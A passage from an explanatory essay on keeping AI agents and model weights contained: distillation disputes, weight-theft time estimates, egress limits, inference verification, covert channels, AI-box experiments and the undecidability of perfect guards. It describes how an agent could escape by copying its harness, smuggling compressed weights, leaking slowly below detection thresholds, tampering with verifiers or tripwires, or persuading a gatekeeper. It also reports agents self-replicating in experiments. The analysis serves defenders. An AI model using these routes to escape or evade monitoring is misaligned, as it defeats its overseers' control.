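There is no public evidence that a leading closed model has taken its own weights out of a company. In *But have the weights left the server*, a LessWrong thread about an OpenAI security incident, one commenter knew of no disclosure that the company's weights had leaked and no reason to believe they had. But Leike's server test can miss a loss of control. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, described a METR exercise in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways that a malicious Claude could start an unauthorised copy of itself within the company. Such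 a copy would run on Anthropic's servers but outside Anthropic's control.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a competitor manage without the weights. The model being trained, called the student, goes through supervised fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model, the teacher. For a prompt $x$, the student's average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H(p_T) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

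The first term on the right depends only on how varied the teacher's answers are, so training the student can't change it. The second term measures how much the student's answers differ from the teacher's, and it reaches zero only when the student gives each answer with the same probability as the teacher does. Training therefore makes the student's answers more like the teacher's.

The formula also shows the limits of distillation. It covers only the prompts that somebody sent to the teacher, so the student may behave quite differently on others. Imitation alone doesn't train the student to outperform the teacher, and the student learns the teacher's mistakes too. The student must already be a capable model, and whoever trains it needs their own hardware.

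Within those limits, distillation can work very well, and it accounts for part of the gains in *RSIBench-Data*. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) points out that distillation is also a legitimate and common technique. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission, and RedMonk notes that providers base their complaints on their terms of service rather than on copyright.

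#### The accusations against Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory listed the American models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

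In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would hardly have slowed them down.

China had rejected similar accusations before the advisory appeared. PC Gamer reported in the spring that the Chinese embassy in Washington had called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander". In another reply, quoted by TechRadar, the embassy said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Neither reply addresses the evidence on particular companies.

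One claim is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calls this "asserted, and unshown". Fable 5 is unlikely to have played a large role, because the June recall meant it had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could still have done a small amount of late training on its answers, and the timing has no bearing on whether it used older Claude models.

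It is also unclear how long such gains last. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that they might not last as providers get better at detecting distillation. A company that depends on copying has to repeat the work for each new teacher model and loses its source if the provider blocks its access, although the models it has already trained will keep working.

### Does an agent need its own weights?

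An agent might escape without its weights by copying only its harness, memory and instructions, then running them on an open-weight model. These files are tiny compared with the weights, and the agent would not have to steal the model. Leike's argument assumes that an agent has to take its weights to escape.

In the Palisade experiment, the Claude and GPT models couldn't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. In some runs, the agent downloaded these weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first server. Opus 4.6 did this most often. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments showed that a harness can also keep working after its model is changed.

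How much the agent would lose depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the number of days since a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many benchmarks, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newest Claude, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

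These gaps change with every release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a similar gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models for tests they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to how an agent would perform on unfamiliar work.

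On these figures, protecting the weights of a public model keeps its abilities from a runaway agent for between three and ten months. The delay is longer for models that a developer uses only internally, which Raschka's comparison leaves out. An agent running on such a model would lose more ability by switching to another.

An agent that switches to a new model might lose its aims as well as some ability. Its written instructions would move with the harness, but any goals or habits that training had put into the old weights would not. The agent could try to train the new model on the old model's answers, but this is distillation and has the same limits. Losing these goals matters most for an agent that tries to preserve its values. A criminal's agent that only has to make money could switch models without that problem.

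Hardware requirements widen the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor already needs several servers full of H100s, and few runaway agents could rent those unnoticed. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best one for a single GPU scored 40. An agent that escaped with a few hundred dollars of cloud credit could run the single-GPU model for a week or two.

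## How fast weights can leave a data centre and how to slow it

An agent's harness could leave a data centre in seconds, but a leading model's weights take up terabytes, which makes them easier to guard than most secrets. They are also easier to guard because few people need to read them. Customers only need the model's answers, so RAND recommends putting the weights behind interfaces that make copying hard.

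A model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, roughly the assumed size of GPT-4, takes up 3.6 terabytes, as much as 1.2 billion pages of plain text. Each text answer is tiny by comparison, but a service that gives 100 million people ten pages a day sends out 3 terabytes daily. A thief inside the servers could try to smuggle the weights out in a small part of that traffic, which the provider can't shut off without closing the service.

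### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts defences by the strongest attacker they can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a rule for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, and the company tracks every copy |
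| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Even authorised staff use interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that anything would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

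In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard for reaching it. The standard gives developers a target but doesn't show that any has met it. In *Security*, an undated talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. Outsiders can't check this guess because companies don't publish their levels.

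### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, built a simple model of a slow theft. The attacker has already taken over an inference server and can read the weights, but has no physical access to it. The provider inspects outgoing traffic and limits it to what users need. The attacker therefore has to send the weights to accounts it controls, inside answers that look normal. The theft takes

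$$T = \frac{M\,c}{E\,N\,s}$$

days, and it succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$. The symbols and their values for a text-only service are:

- $M$ is the size of the weights, $2.88\times10^{13}$ bits.
- $c$ is the fraction of that size left after compression, so $c=1$ means no compression.
- $E$ is the amount of data each user receives per day, 240,000 bits for ten pages of text.
- $N$ is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day, at most 200,000, or 0.2% of an assumed 100 million users.
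- $s$ is the share of the output that can carry stolen data, at most 0.1.
- $p$ is the chance that the provider detects the attack on a given day, 0.001.

Without compression, and with $N$ and $s$ at their limits, the theft takes

$$T = \frac{2.88\times10^{13}}{240{,}000\times200{,}000\times0.1} = 6{,}000 \text{ days},$$

or more than 16 years. The chance of going undetected for that long is $0.999^{6000}$, about 0.25%. If the attacker first compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes about 188 days and succeeds 83% of the time. Compression helps so much because a shorter theft also gives the provider fewer days on which to notice it.

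Images, speech and video make the attacker's job much easier because they need far more data than text. The percentages below are the chances of success.

| What each user receives per day | Bits | No compression | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days (0.25%) | 188 days (83%) |
| The same plus one image | 12.24 million | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (99.6%) |
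| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 242.64 million | 5.9 days (99.4%) | 4.5 hours (over 99.9%) |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 9.24 billion | 3.7 hours (over 99.9%) | 7 minutes (over 99.9%) |

The daily detection rate is an assumption, and it matters most for slow thefts. If the provider had a 1% chance of noticing each day instead of 0.1%, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15% of the time, while the 3.7-day theft would still succeed 96% of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a more active attacker would probably be easier to notice, which their formula leaves out. It also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the hacked server, which the provider might spot.

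A slow theft of a public model may also not be worth much, since an open-weight model might match it within 188 days.

### How far weights can shrink

Providers already run many models compressed to a half or a quarter of their full size. At a quarter, the text-only theft would take 1,500 days and succeed 22% of the time. Brown and colleagues compressed the weights much further because a thief doesn't need the copy to work straight away and can repair it afterwards with additional training. That repair would be too slow and expensive for a provider answering customers.

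They tested two small open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores are from after the repair.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 48.5% |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of text, compared with 7 trillion for the original training. When Brown and colleagues gave random weights the same repair training, the result scored 25.6%, about as well as guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come mostly from the compressed weights.

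The larger model lost much more, but it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of less repair training.

Neither test quite reached the 1/32 compression used in the time estimates, which would be half a bit per weight. The closest result was 0.58 bits per weight, at which the smaller model lost about a quarter of its lead over guessing. The 14-fold compression result has better support, and it implies that stealing the weights through text alone would take about 430 days, with a 65% chance of success.

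Frontier models might compress better, since larger models had smaller errors at the same compression level. With Llama-3-70B, the compressed weights stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. But Brown and colleagues measured only the average error in the weights and didn't test the compressed model on any tasks. Small errors can add up across a model's layers, so nobody knows yet whether the compressed model would still be useful.

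A thief might not need all of the weights. Many models consist partly of separate "experts", and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises developers to set their limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than the files.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a data centre over the network. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way. The provider doesn't have to know how the attack works, so a limit is more dependable than trying to recognise suspicious traffic.

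Output limits suit research environments, where people mostly need short results. One of RAND's options for SL3 lets staff run any code on the weights as long as the total output stays below 1% of the weights' size per year. RAND gives 400 kilobytes per hour as an example, or about 3.5 gigabytes per year.

RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need about six years to take a 1-terabyte model compressed 14-fold, but only about six weeks with all 50, so the quotas also need a cap on the total. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, because an attacker that strong may control the software.

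Output from a public API is harder to limit because the provider has to send as much as its customers need. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt legitimate use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic already uses egress limits.

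Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech. The language model's servers would then need to send out only text, even when the customer receives a picture. They estimate that stealing the language model's weights would then take 6,000 days, as in the text-only case, or 188 days with compression. The image model's weights could still be stolen at the faster rate.

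### Checking that answers are genuine

Instead of sending less, a provider can check that its answers really came from the model. A language model picks its words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If a second computer runs the same model with the same prompt and seed, it should produce almost the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues turned this into a routine check:

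1. The API server records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample and works out what the model should have written.
3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much.

The two computers won't agree perfectly, because tiny rounding differences can change which token comes next. In the experiments, about 98% of tokens had only one acceptable choice. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position $t$, an answer that passes the check can carry at most

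$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits of stolen data. A position with one acceptable token adds zero bits, and a position with two adds one bit. This limit applies however clever the attacker is.

Checking an answer takes less server time than generating it, because the server can process the finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token. The provider also doesn't have to check every answer. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, although the check must still detect the stolen data.

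With Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, the check reduced the information that could leak to under 0.5%, which slows an attacker at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about that much data per day would take over 200 days instead of one.

That comparison assumes an attacker who could otherwise use all of the output. In Brown and colleagues' model, the attacker can use only a tenth of it, so the improvement is smaller. If $s$ fell from 0.1 to 0.005, the 188-day theft would take 3,750 days and its chance of success would drop from 83% to about 2%. The check covers only text, so it wouldn't stop data leaving in images or speech.

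The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives a false-positive rate below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, while the list of contributions gives $10^{-2}\%$, or 0.01%. These rates apply to single tokens. If errors were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false flag in 99% of 500-token answers, compared with about 5% of them at a 0.01% rate.

### Catching patient thieves

Even a low rate of false flags becomes a problem if the provider checks answers for months. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried a simple alarm that went off as soon as the earlier check flagged one token as dangerous. It went off within 250 answers in 98–100% of the streams of harmless traffic. This would happen even at the lower false-positive rate of 0.01%, because 250 answers from Qwen3-30B contained about 70,000 tokens, enough for seven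 false flags. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how a provider should combine the flags.

The newer method adds up weak evidence across whole answers. In simplified form, the evidence after $J$ answers is

$$M_J = \prod_{j=1}^{J}\big(1+\lambda_j(A_j-q)\big).$$

Here $A_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ contains a mismatch larger than a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often such mismatches occur in harmless traffic, and $\lambda_j$, chosen using only earlier answers, sets how strongly answer $j$ counts. The full method averages seven versions with different thresholds.

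On harmless traffic, each new answer leaves the evidence the same or lower on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If we allow another 0.5% for a mistake in estimating $q$, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%, however long the provider watches. The guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same, so an update may require new measurements.

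Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models. In every test stream, it caught an attacker who couldn't see the seed, taking a median of 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms.

An attacker who knew the seed could stay closer to normal behaviour by leaking more slowly. On Qwen3-32B, the method caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. At 0.010 bits, it caught only 5.6% of streams within 250 answers. On Qwen3-30B, it caught none at the three speeds tested, which went up to 0.030 bits per token. This model and OLMoE, where the method also did poorly, produced more harmless mismatches, which helped hide the leak. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but four models are too few to show whether that design is the cause.

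These missed leaks are far too slow to steal a large model. A leak of 0.030 bits per token would take about 60 years, assuming the number of accounts, ten pages per account per day and 1/32 compression used in Brown and colleagues' example. But it could carry a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, little more than one account receives in a day. That key could be all a thief needs if they already have an encrypted backup of the weights.

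### Sending customers less

A provider could set a stricter egress limit if legitimate answers took up less space. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to shrink them. Compressing text with a language model reduced chat messages to 18% of their original size without losing any information. Small add-ons trained for particular topics brought this down to 9%.

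When the exact wording doesn't matter, the model can also write a shorter answer before compression. On competition mathematics, this reduced the size to 3.9%, compared with 7.3% for ordinary answers. Halving legitimate traffic doubles the time a theft takes if the provider also halves its egress limit. If the old limit stays in place, the attacker can use the freed capacity.

The most extreme version resembles the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own answer. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave Opus's servers, because a copy of Haiku there can produce the same questions. A full answer from Opus would have taken thousands of bits.

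The researchers measured how many problems Haiku recovered out of those that Opus had solved and Haiku had not. They also had Haiku answer its own questions to see how much it gained just from checking its work.

| Benchmark | Problems | Recovered with Haiku's answers | Recovered with Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
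| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Python programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Haiku recovered 23–72% of the missed problems on the five easier benchmarks and 7–38% on the three harder ones. But it did almost as well by questioning itself, so most of the gain didn't come from Opus's ten bits. In 31% of the recovered problems, Opus had answered yes to every question. Opus also had the correct answer when it replied, which it wouldn't have for a real customer's problem.

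Better questions might improve recovery, which rose to 51.5% on Python programming when Opus wrote the questions too. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. Nobody has tested the protocol on open-ended work such as writing or giving advice.

Even if each of the 200,000 accounts received ten such replies a day and the attacker controlled every bit of them, stealing the weights at 1/32 compression would take about 123 years. Rinberg and colleagues propose keeping the strongest models behind limits like this and letting a weaker model write the text that customers see. Customers would then get much less of the stronger model's ability, and the limit would not protect the weaker model's own weights, because that model would still send out ordinary text.

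### Changing or marking the weights

A developer can also try to make the weights harder to steal. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, but this made its weights only 3–10% harder to compress. Even a 10% increase would lengthen the 188-day theft by less than three weeks.

They also tested Shlegeris's 2023 proposal to keep rearranging the weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times would no longer fit together. In their tests, an attacker could undo this for a single layer with little effort, but recovering the whole model looked much harder.

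A forensic watermark worked better. It hides a 128-bit record of when and where a copy existed, so a developer can trace a stolen model to a particular data centre or server. Adding the record to one layer took a tenth of a second on an A100 GPU. The whole record was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but Brown and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it.

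A watermark could help expose a stolen model that someone releases as their own, since the developer could download the weights and look for the mark, but it doesn't slow the theft. If the thief keeps the model private, the developer may have nothing to inspect.

### What gets past these defences

The time estimates all assume that the weights leave over a network. A 4-terabyte portable drive would hold the whole 3.6-terabyte model, and at 1 gigabyte per second, copying it would take an hour. At SL3, RAND therefore recommends that several people approve each new copy and that no more than 20 be able to make one. At SL4, it also recommends banning devices near the equipment. Some of its experts thought the weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with any kind of access fell to the low tens, while others saw no need for such a drastic cut.

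Weights are slow to copy out because they are large, but small secrets don't have this protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the methods behind a model. An egress limit that delays the theft of the weights for years might not delay the theft of a working harness by a day. Distillation also gets past these defences, since it uses only the service's normal answers.

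Verification fails if the attacker controls the verifier, changes the logs or can predict which answers it will check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running verifiers on isolated machines under separate teams, or using a version of the code from before the break-in. They also suggest limiting the verifier's output to little more than its verdict, so that the weights can't leave through it. This separation is harder to maintain when an AI agent writes much of a company's code. If the same agent works on both the inference server and the verifier, one harmful change could affect both unless someone independent reviews it.

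## What the theory of boxing shows

An egress limit covers only the routes out that its designers know about. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied leaks through parts of a computer that nobody built for communication. AI safety researchers later studied the same problem for programs that might try to escape.

### Channels that nobody intended

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs another person's program on private data. Suppose the program prepares tax returns. If it makes mistakes, the customer at least has a wrong return to complain about. If it secretly passes the customer's income to its owner, there will usually be no sign of it. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

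- A storage channel is any place where the program can write and an outsider can read. For example, the program might create a temporary file that its owner looks for.
- A legitimate channel carries output that has to leave anyway. The owner gets a copy of the bill, so the program could encode a few digits of the customer's income in the price.
- A covert channel is something that nobody meant to carry information at all. A busy program slows down others on the same computer, so the owner could run one of those and time it.

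Security engineers now usually count storage channels as covert channels too. Fixing bugs won't remove every covert channel, because a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains.

Noise doesn't close a covert channel either. Suppose the program sends one bit per second by working or pausing, and the owner reads each bit correctly with probability $p = 0.51$, barely better than tossing a coin. With good error correction, the channel can still carry

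$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.00029$$

bits per second, or about 25 bits a day. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about ten days.

Total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program, would stop every leak. Lampson thought this impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system, so he proposed less restrictive rules. The program must keep no memory between calls, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The customer must determine what the program puts into the bill and the covert channels. To enforce this, the operating system might have to slow the program down or add unnecessary disk activity to hide the real pattern.

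Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 comment by Steven Lipner, who concluded that engineers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance by an unreasonable amount. Lampson had already suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry, a less demanding option for customers who can accept a small leak.

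A self-improving agent can't follow the rule about memory, because it improves by keeping what it learned in earlier rounds.

### The person who reads the answers

The leaks Lampson described required a dishonest owner to receive the information. An AI in a box may have no such recipient, but somebody reads its answers, and that person may be able to let it out.

In March 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, ran an experiment with a volunteer who doubted that an AI could talk its way out of a box. Yudkowsky played the AI in a private online chat, and the volunteer played the gatekeeper and had to keep talking for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay him $10 if the AI stayed in the box. The gatekeeper let the AI out, and so did a second gatekeeper in July, with $20 at stake.

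In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, which he played after people offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost two and then stopped. With only three releases in five games, the true release rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been chosen at random. Nobody else can study why the arguments worked, because the players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

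Yudkowsky's AI-box games count against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to say no will always keep saying it. A more persuasive AI would presumably win more often than Yudkowsky did. But the rules he wrote down after the second game make the experiment a poor model of a laboratory. There is only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has offered, such as a cancer cure, the AI player decides how the test turns out.

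Other rules make the game harder for the AI than real life. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly releases it. Persuading the gatekeeper to grant a limited internet connection doesn't count, although a real AI might need nothing more.

Later amateur games add little. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one game as gatekeeper and one as the AI. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. One commenter on that post said they would have told a real AI that they wanted to think overnight and ask other smart people. Any laboratory could require gatekeepers to do this, although the game's rules forbid it.

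### Oracles and simulated worlds

An AI has fewer opportunities to persuade people if it can say less. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Boxing hinders an oracle less than an agent, since an oracle may not need tools or a network. But an oracle that answers open-ended questions has the same text channel that Yudkowsky used.

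*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a stricter form of boxing, suggested by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that allows only yes-or-no answers. An answer of $k$ bits can be any of $2^k$ messages. Operators can plan for both answers to a yes-or-no question, and perhaps for the 1,024 that ten bits allow, but not for the more than $10^{30}$ that 100 bits allow. Even a single bit can do harm if people act on a wrong answer, for instance about whether a drug is safe.

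Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and releasing an answer only if they all agree. As with repeated tests in a self-improvement loop, this helps little unless the errors are independent, and copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes.

Another proposal is to put the AI in a simulated world, where it could act freely without affecting the real one. People would study its behaviour before deciding whether to give it access to anything else. But watching the AI lets information out, and what people see could influence them. The designers would also have to keep information about people from getting in, because the AI could use it to work out what would persuade them. A large language model already has this information, since it learned from enormous amounts of human writing. A simulated world is therefore more promising for testing weak systems than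 for holding very capable ones.

### Boxing as a way to test

Bostrom classes boxing as capability control, which limits what an AI can do. He also includes tripwires, which shut the system down if it behaves dangerously. He treats capability control as a supplement to giving the AI acceptable goals, because a more intelligent AI will be better at finding flaws in its restrictions. The writer Vernor Vinge went further and called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. He compared the AI to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards.

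In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy agree that a box can't be the long-term solution. They want a box for testing, since developers are unlikely to get an AI's values right on the first try. Their guidelines cover human factors and sensitive information as well as technical barriers.

One recommendation is to combine several different kinds of barrier, so that a flaw in one doesn't open the whole box. A search of a public database of software vulnerabilities found that every major sandboxing product it covered had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. Disconnecting the machine from the internet isn't enough either, because the AI could still tamper with the tests, the monitoring or the hardware.

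A tripwire also needs its own barrier, so that the AI can't disable it or learn how it works. Robeyns and colleagues' self-improving coding agent would fail this requirement because its overseer was part of the code it could edit.

### Can a guard recognise every harmful program?

Suppose the box itself is perfect, and somebody has to decide whether the AI inside may act on the world. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no computer program could make this decision correctly in every case. They start from four premises:

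1. The AI runs a program $R$ on an input $D$, which describes the state of the world, and then acts on the result.
2. The guard must stop $R$ if it would harm people and allow it otherwise. It must always reach an answer, and the answer must always be right.
3. $R$ could be any program at all, because a superintelligence could run anything that a general-purpose computer can.
4. The AI has at least one action that harms people and takes a finite time. In the proof, this is called HarmHumans.

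The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every other program. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a second program that takes any program's code as input and uses the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own code. The second program would run forever if the checker predicted stopping, and stop if it predicted running forever. Given its own code, the second program would do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker can't be perfect.

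Now take any program $T$ with any input $I$, and put it inside another program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

The harmful action comes only after $T$ has stopped. If $T$ never stops, nobody gets hurt. A guard that can always recognise harm must therefore satisfy

$$\mathrm{Harm}\big(\mathrm{HaltHarm},(T,I)\big)=\text{true} \iff T(I)\text{ halts}.$$

Using the guard to check the matching version of HaltHarm would show whether any given program stops. The guard would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do, so no such guard can exist.

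Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment is impossible in principle. They accept that a guard could still be useful in practice, but say it would have a small error rate even in the best case. Even a small rate matters at scale, because a guard that made one mistake per million decisions would make about ten mistakes a day if a fleet of agents needed ten million decisions daily.

### What the proof leaves open

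The proof is sound, but it concerns a guard that has to handle every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that engineers deal with particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The response adds that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs.

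That suggestion doesn't suit a coding agent, whose job is to write and run programs that nobody has checked. A time limit helps more, because the guard can find out whether a program will stop within an hour by running an isolated copy for an hour. The guard can't use this test to predict how people and other computers will react to the program's output. That prediction may be extremely difficult, but not because of the halting problem.

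In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' wider claim that nobody can always tell whether a machine is intelligent. They based this claim on Rice's theorem, a general result about what programs can't determine about other programs. Fox built a separate mathematical framework for traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and found that Rice's theorem doesn't generally settle whether a machine has them. The traits may still be hard to check, but an impossibility claim about any one of them needs its own proof.

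#### A guard that may refuse

The theorem also assumes that the guard must allow every harmless program. A cautious guard could instead block any program that it can't prove safe within, for example, ten minutes. It would therefore block HaltHarm with a $T$ that it can't analyse. If its definition of harm is right and its proofs are valid, it will never let a harmful program through.

Such a guard must wrongly refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only a finite number, someone could list them all as exceptions. The guard and the list together would then separate harmful programs from harmless ones without error, which the theorem rules out. In practice, a developer needs to know how many of the refused programs somebody needed.

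#### Limiting what can get out

A box can also work without predicting anything. If a computer has no connection to a power station, no program on it can send the power station a command, whether or not anyone can tell when the program will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this kind of isolation in their proof, where they assume that running $T$ harms nobody because $T$ is cut off from the outside world.

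The theorem's limits therefore apply when someone has to judge what may pass through a channel between the AI and the outside world, and an AI that people want to use needs such channels. The theorem does not address whether the barriers themselves can hold.

### What a safe box costs

A computer sealed in a metal room with no cables would be a very secure box, but nobody could use the AI inside. Each connection that makes the AI useful can also let through data or actions that were not intended, and a coding agent typically needs several connections.

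| Opening | Why the agent needs it | What else can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Model API | The model runs on another company's servers | Private files that the harness includes in its requests |
| Tools | The agent has to run commands and use other services | Actions that the user didn't intend |
| Package source | Its code depends on other people's software | Untrusted code coming in, and information going out in requests |
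| Test results | The loop has to know which changes helped | Clues about how to score well without doing the task |
| Human reader | Someone has to use the work | Misleading arguments, or code with a flaw the reader misses |

An operator can narrow most of these openings. A private copy of approved packages, for example, removes the need to contact a public source. But the agent then can't install a new package until someone approves it, and a frustrated user may look for a way around the rule. Babcock and colleagues worry that if a container is too awkward to use, a researcher will eventually break something important to security to get on with the work. A slightly weaker container that nobody bypasses could be safer. They divide containment into light, medium and heavy levels so that developers can match the inconvenience to the risk.

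The trade-off is easier when a simple program can check the result. If someone wants to know whether a mathematical statement is true, the AI can write a long formal proof, a small checker can examine it inside the box, and only the verdict has to come out. Nobody needs to read the AI's text, and the AI can't get a false statement approved unless the checker has a flaw. This wouldn't work for a business plan, because no program can check whether it is good advice. Software falls in between, since tests can confirm that it does what the user asked but rarely that it does nothing else.

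### Where a compound agent breaks the assumptions

The classic boxing arguments are mostly about one AI on one machine, with one person deciding whether to let it out. Another common premise is that the AI leaving the box is the one that passed the tests. Few of the agents in the earlier sections fit this description.

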